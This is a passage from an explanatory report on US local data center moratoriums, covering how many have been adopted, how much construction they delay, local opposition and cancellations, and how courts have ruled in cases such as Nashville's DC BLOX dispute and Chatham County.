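Of the 213 dated entries, 59 are from 2025 and 130 are from the first four months of 2026, an increase from about five a month to more than 30. Ohio has the most entries with 35, followed by Michigan with 34, Georgia with 24 and North Carolina with 19. Some state totals partly reflect older disputes over cryptocurrency mining. In Washington State, for example, ten of the 11 entries mention mining and only four mention data centers.

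Bommarito also analyzed the wording of 348 texts. This set is larger than the inventory of 222 entries, probably because it includes extensions and other documents that he left out of the inventory, so the percentages do not describe the inventory exactly. Most of the texts lack a definition or any exemptions, and only about one in five contain the detailed findings that courts expect. In about 64 percent, officials say they will study data centers or whatever else they are halting, and the rest are harder to defend as planning measures. Among the 154 texts with a stated length, the shortest pause is 90 days, the median is a year and the longest is ten years.

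Bommarito prepared the paper with AI research and drafting tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and takes responsibility for any errors. It is safer to check a particular entry against the ordinance before relying on it. The overall trend is better supported, because later counts by news organizations also show rapid growth.

### Three delayed projects

SemiAnalysis reviewed projects one at a time to estimate how much construction the moratoriums delayed, which a count of moratoriums doesn't show. In September, it found roughly 20 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with local restrictions and expected delays for 1.5 gigawatts of it (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). By mid-October, the figures had risen to about 21 and 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.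 The Economist also cited the October estimate.

About 11 percent of the capacity in moratorium areas was likely to be late. That amount equals 6 percent of what SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027, though the three projects were not necessarily due that year. But the estimate grew by half in about a month.

The number is so low partly because many pauses cover land where nobody was about to build. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, looked at four Indiana counties with moratoriums: Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White. None had a data center, and the firm knew of no plans there beyond an early stage.

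Elsewhere, the developer already had the kind of approval that the pause blocked, as with Project Flex in Lyon Township, Michigan, and Meta's campus in Tulsa.

A developer also may not need a permit until the pause is over. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data center. The developer can work on engineering, financing and the grid connection during a one-year pause, then apply for its building permit without losing much time.

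But that works only if the pause ends on schedule, and several places, including Oklahoma City and Baltimore County, have extended theirs. A project that could easily wait one year might not manage two. If extensions remain common, later audits could find much more delay.

SemiAnalysis also leaves out projects that it considers unlikely to be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed Maine's vetoed moratorium because the state had less than 5 megawatts planned. Yet the project in Jay that led to the veto was large enough to meet the bill's 20-megawatt threshold, so SemiAnalysis apparently did not count it. Excluding such projects makes sense in a construction forecast, but it hides any that a pause ended before they became likely to be built.

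The firm has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its data center model to large investors and technology companies. Only subscribers can see the details of individual projects, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. Long delays from moratoriums would also undermine the firm's forecasts of rapid growth. But its customers pay to learn about delays early, and it has published several that embarrassed developers.

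### Texas, and projects nobody proposed

The October estimate excludes Texas's permit freeze, which may be the most important pause in the country. On September 21, the state froze data center permits from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. Unlike Governor Abbott's August halt on grid connections, the freeze also affects data centers with their own power plants.

Barkin and colleagues call a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. They expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2028, about 18 of them in Texas. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, aimed to file its audit report on December 10, but filing it would not automatically restart permits. If the freeze lasted until the legislative session ends on May 31, 2027, it would run for about eight months. Oregon took a similar step on October 9, when it extended an earlier freeze on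 state land to air and water-discharge permits, until July 2027.

These state measures threaten data center capacity due in 2028 more than capacity due in 2027. In the 20 states with the most capacity due in 2027, about three-quarters of it was already under construction by November. Most of the capacity due in 2028 was not yet under construction.

The audit also can't count projects that developers never proposed. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, lists several places that acted before any developer applied. Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause, and Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month one. Some developers probably ruled out these places without applying.

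### Local opposition stops more than moratoriums do

Data Center Watch's totals are very different from the SemiAnalysis estimate. Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, adds up the announced value of data centers that local opposition has blocked or delayed by any means. The figures below come from its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* and *Q1 2026* (2026), Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

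| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to early 2025 | Not stated | $64 billion |
| 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Opponents had delayed $46 billion worth of the projects in the first row and blocked $18 billion worth. Delays can be short; Saline Township's rejection of the Related Digital campus, for example, lasted only five weeks.

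Dollar values are also a rough measure. Fortune put the cost of the Saline campus at $16 billion, while Planet Detroit reported $7 billion. A few discrepancies that large could substantially change a quarterly total. Data Center Watch, like SemiAnalysis, sells its detailed findings.

Still, opponents stop many projects without a moratorium. Heatmap counted 25 data centers, totaling 4.7 gigawatts, that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, according to Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025*. That is twice the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the 2026 moratoriums to delay, and the cancellations came before most of those moratoriums existed. By August 2026, Heatmap had counted more than 50 further cancellations. If those averaged the same size, they would total over 9 gigawatts.

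About 40 percent of projects that face sustained local opposition are eventually canceled, according to a Heatmap review cited in Gizmodo's *Data center project cancellations quadrupled in 2025 as locals fight back*. In Michigan, developers or officials scrapped roughly 71 percent of contested proposals, according to The Next Web. Projects often end when a council refuses to rezone the land or when the developer expects to lose, as in Monterey Park.

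Knuhtsen and colleagues would not count most of these cancellations as lost construction, arguing that nearly all the canceled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. If a developer proposes several sites but intends to build on only one, losing a site may not reduce total construction. That argument is persuasive for the country's computing capacity, but a town that rejected a project still kept it out.

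Opposition can also delay a well-financed project. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe an Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that planned to generate its own power from gas. State regulators received about 7,155 comments on the air permits, ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision by three months. The developer then switched from turbines to fuel cells, but it still needed a gas pipeline, and the state refused to let one cross state land. Oracle had told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get power in 2029.

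Shortages of power and equipment also cause delays. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centers due in 2026 would not open on time, for reasons including shortages and local opposition. SemiAnalysis disputes this and says Sightline's list contains too many speculative projects. Estimates for 2027 also differ. The Next Web cited a JPMorgan finding that construction had not begun on 60 percent of the capacity planned for that year, while SemiAnalysis put the share under construction at three-quarters. The two firms are probably counting different projects.

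### Pauses near cities, projects in the country

Tilton found that only 25 percent of the local measures were in rural areas, although developers plan to build two-thirds of new data centers there. Most rural places where a data center is planned therefore probably have no moratorium, which may be another reason the moratoriums have delayed so little construction.

Several large cities are among the metropolitan places in that count. Seattle's council voted unanimously on June 9 to pause large new data centers after receiving more than 98,000 emails, and Minneapolis put a six-month pause on data center buildings over 350,000 square feet, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*. Even without a moratorium, such cities have little room for the biggest campuses.

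Tilton classified places by county, so some of those counted as metropolitan are rural. Saline Township, a farming community, counts as metropolitan because it is in the same county as Ann Arbor. Many of the metropolitan pauses in Michigan and Georgia likewise cover farmland at the edge of an urban region, where developers often look for sites.

About 27 percent of the data center opposition groups on Facebook in June were rural, close to the rural share of the measures. Tilton suggests that rural residents find it harder to organize because many have no local newspaper and developers disclose little. Metropolitan areas have also lived with data centers for longer. Rural governments had enacted 151 measures in 34 states by August, and that number may grow as more projects reach rural areas.

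There is little direct evidence that moratoriums pushed projects from one place to another, though some towns clearly fear it. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota, and Harpersville acted after developers had approached its neighbors. Both pauses followed nearby projects, so neither is evidence that a pause made a developer move.

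Construction figures also don't show developers leaving the states with the most pauses. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026, even though Georgia had the third-highest number of entries in Bommarito's inventory, according to figures from the real estate firm CBRE (Vincent 2026). Developers had probably won approval for much of that work before the pauses began. But CBRE found that local approvals had become a constraint on new sites, along with power and fiber-optic connections. Aton reports that differing local rules add time and expense even to projects that can continue, partly because companies now have to lobby hundreds of local governments.

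## How moratoriums have fared in court

By December 2026, courts had ruled on only a few data center moratoriums, and several of those rulings did not settle the main dispute. Developers had more success arguing that a local government had broken state law than making claims under the US Constitution. A federal judge dismissed most of a challenge to Nashville's moratorium, but other judges ruled against the moratoriums in Chatham County, North Carolina, and Imperial County, California.

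### What state law requires

A court first asks whether the state gave the local government power to pause development. Bommarito counts 13 states with statutes that expressly authorize moratoriums and two, Pennsylvania and Virginia, that prohibit them. Elsewhere, a local government may have to rely on its general power to protect public health and welfare (police power). Courts disagree about whether that is enough. According to Columbia Law School, a Louisiana appeals court in 1979 traced zoning to police power and considered whether the measure was reasonable. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2001 that a township's power to pass zoning did not necessarily include the power to suspend it.

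The measure must also have the right legal form, usually an ordinance. Officials have to publish notice, hold any required hearing and get enough votes, which in some states means more than a simple majority. Bommarito identifies procedural mistakes as the most common reason courts strike down moratoriums.

Courts also expect written findings that explain what the existing rules lack, what harm could follow and why the government needs a pause to prevent it. The government then has to do the study it promised. Bommarito advises officials to assign the work and start at once, because a judge will ask what they accomplished during the pause.

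Judges are much more lenient about whether a moratorium is a good idea than about whether it meets legal requirements. Since 1926, when the Supreme Court upheld the zoning of Euclid, Ohio, they have generally deferred to local officials on any zoning question that is "fairly debatable." A developer therefore gains little by arguing that data centers are harmless. It has a better chance if it can show that officials failed to give required notice, that they made a finding without evidence or that the law exempts its project.

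### Takings, due process and equal treatment

The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can amount to a taking even if the owner keeps the land. If it permanently removes all economic use of the land, the government usually has to pay. In most other cases, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a Supreme Court case about a proposed office tower above New York's Grand Central Terminal:

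- the economic impact on the owner
- how much the rule interferes with "investment-backed expectations," meaning plans on which the owner reasonably spent money
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it applies broadly or singles out one owner

In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court considered a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe. Landowners argued that a ban on all use of their land, however temporary, automatically entitled them to compensation. The Court disagreed, 6 to 3, partly because the land would recover its value when the freeze ended. It held that judges should weigh the *Penn Central* factors instead. But the majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism." Most data center pauses are easier to defend than the Tahoe freeze, because an owner can still farm the land or build something else.

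The Fourteenth Amendment forbids local governments to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. A developer who challenges a moratorium on this ground must first identify a property right. Land ownership counts, but a company generally has a right to a permit only if the law gives officials little discretion to refuse it. The developer must then show that the procedure was unfair or the decision arbitrary. Arbitrariness is hard to prove because studying noise and power use is normally a rational reason for a pause.

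The same amendment guarantees equal protection, which requires governments to treat similar people and companies alike. They can still treat data centers differently from warehouses if they have a rational reason. A single company can win if officials deliberately treated it worse than a comparable one for no rational reason. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reported that developers across the country were accusing cities and counties of aiming moratoriums at them.

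### An invented example of the Penn Central test

Suppose a developer owns 120 acres worth $6 million as a data center site or $2.4 million as a warehouse site. The zoning allowed data centers by right when the developer bought the land, and the developer has since spent $500,000 on engineering. The township now pauses data centers above 10 megawatts for a year while it studies noise and water, but still allows warehouses.

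The economic impact depends mostly on the delay. If land investors expect a 10 percent annual return, a site that will be worth $6 million in a year is worth about $5.45 million today.

| Township's decision | Value of the land today | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | $6.00 million | None |
| One-year pause | $5.45 million | 9% |
| Pause extended to three years | $4.51 million | 25% |
| Permanent ban | $2.40 million | 60% |

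A 9 percent loss is too small to help the developer much. In *Penn Central*, the Court cited the Euclid case, where zoning had reduced land value by 75 percent without a taking.

The developer's strongest factor is its expectations, because it bought the land and paid engineers under rules that allowed the project. But it had no permit, and buyers know that zoning can change. This factor would be even weaker if the developer had bought the land after the township began discussing a pause.

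The character of the pause favors the township, because the pause applies to every large data center, has an end date and gives officials time to do a study. That could change if emails showed that officials chose the 10-megawatt limit to target this one project, or if nobody started the study.

The township would very likely win. Repeated extensions would make the case closer, but even a permanent ban might survive. If the developer did win, it would normally get money for the lost use of its land, not permission to build. An award of around $545,000 would matter little to a company planning a billion-dollar campus. A developer that wants to build has more to gain from claiming a vested right under state law.

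### Nashville and the data center beside the zoo

DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, wanted to build a 10-megawatt data center beside the Nashville Zoo and paid $23 million for the site in July 2026. More than 500,000 people signed a petition against the project. On July 21 the council of Metro Nashville, the combined city and county government, unanimously paused data center permits until December 1 and passed strict permanent rules at the same meeting, according to Nashville Scene. Two weeks later it voted 27 to 5 to let the city buy the land or take it by eminent domain (Bavto, 2026, *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo*).

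DC BLOX sued in federal court on August 11 and called the pause a "targeted attack." Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reported its two main arguments. The company claimed a vested right because the zoning allowed a data center when it applied for permits. It also accused Metro of continuing to process another data center's application while holding up DC BLOX's. If the two projects were comparable, that would be useful evidence of unequal treatment. Officials usually defend a pause by saying they need time to write rules, but the council had weakened that defense by adopting the rules the same evening as the pause.

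In October the judge dismissed most of the suit, Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported that one reason was DC BLOX's inconsistency about which property interest it was asserting. The judge also refused to block the pause while the case continued but gave the company 21 days to file clearer claims, Byrom (2026) reported in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*. The ruling was a clear win for Nashville, but a dismissal that lets the company try again does not establish that the pause was constitutional.

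The pause expired on December 1, and a federal judge was due to hear arguments in the case that day. The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) called the hearing an appeal, but appeals go to a panel of judges in a higher court, so this one more likely concerned a revised complaint or a request to reconsider. The outcome was not public by December 5.

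Two days after the hearing, Nashville's Board of Zoning Appeals considered whether the old or new rules applied to the project. Zoning administrator Joel Hargis had sided with DC BLOX. He had classified the building as a warehouse after receiving its floor plans on July 17, four days before the council acted, and wrote that Tennessee law required him to use the rules in force when the company applied. The zoo's lawyer, Bill Herbert, argued that "building permits vest upon issuance."

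The board unanimously found that DC BLOX had no vested right, according to The Nashville Focal's *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026). Montesinos's *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* (2026) also reported the decision. Although the pause is over, the permanent rules from July therefore block the project for now, because they prohibit large data centers within half a mile of a zoo. The company said it was considering its next steps, which could include a court challenge.

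### A Nashville case about an indefinite hold

Another lawsuit against Nashville went better for the developer, though it did not involve data centers. SW Nashville bought a vacant lot in 2022 and applied to build a mixed-use project. According to Pacific Legal Foundation, whose lawyers represent the company, the planning commission held up the permit for four years while it considered taking part of the lot for a road. A district court dismissed the company's suit.

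On August 14 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, reversed that dismissal. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that the court found the company's takings and due process claims ripe, meaning ready for a judge to decide. The company still has to prove them. Inverse Condemnation (2026), a property law blog, explains that federal courts usually require a final decision by local officials out of caution, not because they lack the power to hear the case without one.

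The ruling could help developers facing a pause with no end date or one that officials keep extending. It is less useful against a short pause like Nashville's, which lasted 19 weeks. It also binds the federal court in Ohio that is hearing Thor's suit against Urbana.

### Chatham County's two-day zoning letter

ECO TIP West, a land development company, planned a data center in Chatham County, North Carolina, with a capacity of 750 megawatts, 75 times that of DC BLOX's project. The site is in an industrial area that the county rezoned in 2018 to attract large employers.

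In October 2025 the company needed proof of zoning to keep its place in Duke Energy's queue for power. ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) describes a rush to meet a 5:30 p.m. deadline on October 29. The county issued an official zoning interpretation that day, and the next day its planning director confirmed in writing that the zoning allowed a data center on the land by right.

Chatham County imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers on February 11, 2026. Officials wanted time to study the effects on infrastructure, water, energy, noise and pollution, according to the county's *Data Center Moratorium*. ECO TIP West asked for an exemption at the hearing and again in a letter, but the county refused. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the company sued in April, arguing that the county had rushed the ordinance without the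 required findings and also that its project was exempt.

A North Carolina state judge exempted a data center developer that had spent $11 million on its project from a one-year moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. In its summary, Law360 also describes the judge as rejecting the moratorium, so it is unclear whether it still applies to other developers. The summary does not give the legal ground. The most likely ground is North Carolina's exemption for developers who spend substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval.

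The county had a reasonable argument against that exemption. ECO TIP West started spending in 2022, so it may have spent much of the $11 million before the October letter, and a letter about zoning does not approve a particular building. But the company also cited other county and state permits, and it interpreted state law to mean that the zoning letter was itself a development permit. Officials who expect to pause data centers should be careful about issuing such letters, even in response to a routine request from a utility.

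### Imperial County's missing emergency

Imperial County, in southeastern California, adopted its pause under the state's procedure for urgent moratoriums, which requires a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. In September a court struck down the pause because the county had not provided enough evidence of such a threat, according to *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026).

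The county's stated purpose was to study the impact of large data centers. That would often justify an ordinary moratorium, but a need for more information does not by itself show an immediate danger. The county could try to show such a danger with evidence about a specific project, such as a forecast of its water use or generator exhaust. It was already working on a new moratorium when Dodd reported the ruling.

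Despite the decision, the developer of the data center planned there must still complete a full environmental review, which a judge required in a separate ruling about three weeks earlier. That requirement applies whether or not the county adopts another pause.

### Greene County keeps its pause for now

In Greene County, Missouri, which includes Springfield, a company connected to the developer Trent Overhue argued that the county's moratorium was harming its business and questioned whether the moratorium was legal. Drew (2026) reported on November 10, in *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*, that a court had refused to issue an injunction against it.

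Drew's summary does not give the court's reason. When deciding on an early injunction, a judge usually asks whether the company is likely to win and whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. Money can often repair lost business, so a company can fail to get an injunction and still win the case later. The decision lets Greene County continue its pause but is weak evidence that the pause is lawful.

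### Pauses that ended without a trial

Some governments gave up a pause because their own lawyers doubted it was legal or because someone threatened to sue. Logan County, Illinois, adopted a 12-month moratorium in May. *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reports that by early July the state's attorney, the elected prosecutor who also advises the county, had declared it invalid. The county board could then vote as soon as August on land-use applications for a $5 billion data center that Hut 8 proposed near Latham. No judge had ruled on the pause, so the opinion does not settle whether other Illinois counties can adopt one.

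Hood County, Texas, which had rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator's legal threat, later defeated a lawsuit by the developers of two proposed data centers. The developers claimed that their concept plan had been approved automatically, but District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the suit in July, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The county therefore kept its power to review the projects even though it had no moratorium.

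Hill County, also in Texas, went ahead with a pause of up to a year in May. A developer soon sued in federal court for $100 million. *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) accuses three members of the county's governing body of voting for a pause they had no legal power to impose. The commissioners unanimously repealed the pause two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a checklist for data center developers, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). County Judge Shane Brassell, the county's top elected official, thought the checklist was legally sounder. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) attributes the repeal to the suit.

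North Carolina expressly allows moratoriums, but legal concerns can still stop one. In Forsyth County, a proposal failed in the fall after the county attorney warned of possible lawsuits (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

### What separated the winners from the losers

ECO TIP West and DC BLOX differ most clearly in what each had in writing before the pause. The county had confirmed to ECO TIP West more than three months earlier that its land could hold a data center. DC BLOX had no building permit, only a zoning administrator's classification that was at most four days old. State law also differs. North Carolina's statute lists the projects that a moratorium cannot stop, while in Nashville the two sides disagreed about when a developer's rights vest. Thor's case in Urbana resembles both, because the city's zoning allowed data centers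 by right but Thor filed its site plan only days before the council first considered a pause.

Local governments were most vulnerable when a statute set a specific test, as in Imperial County, or when their authority was in doubt, as in Texas. They did better when a developer asked a judge to block a moratorium before ruling on the whole case. None of the published accounts reports an award of damages over a data center moratorium, though the threat of a $100 million claim was enough to make Hill County back down.

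In early December 2026, none of the court rulings below was clearly under appeal, but most of the disputes could continue:

| Place | Latest decision | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville | Judge dismissed most of the suit; zoning board found no vested right | The federal case and a possible challenge to the board's decision |
| Chatham County | Judge exempted ECO TIP West | Whether the county appeals; WFAE lists the pause as ending in February 2027 |
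| Imperial County | Court struck down the pause | A replacement moratorium and the project's environmental review |
| Greene County | Court refused an injunction | Whether the pause is legal |
| Logan County | State's attorney declared the pause invalid | No court ruling on the pause |
| Hood County | Commissioners rejected the pause | No pause to challenge |

There are too few rulings to tell how most moratoriums would fare in court, especially since many places had no developer with a project far enough along to justify a lawsuit. Developers who do sue tend to have land, money already spent and sometimes a permit, so their cases are probably stronger than average.
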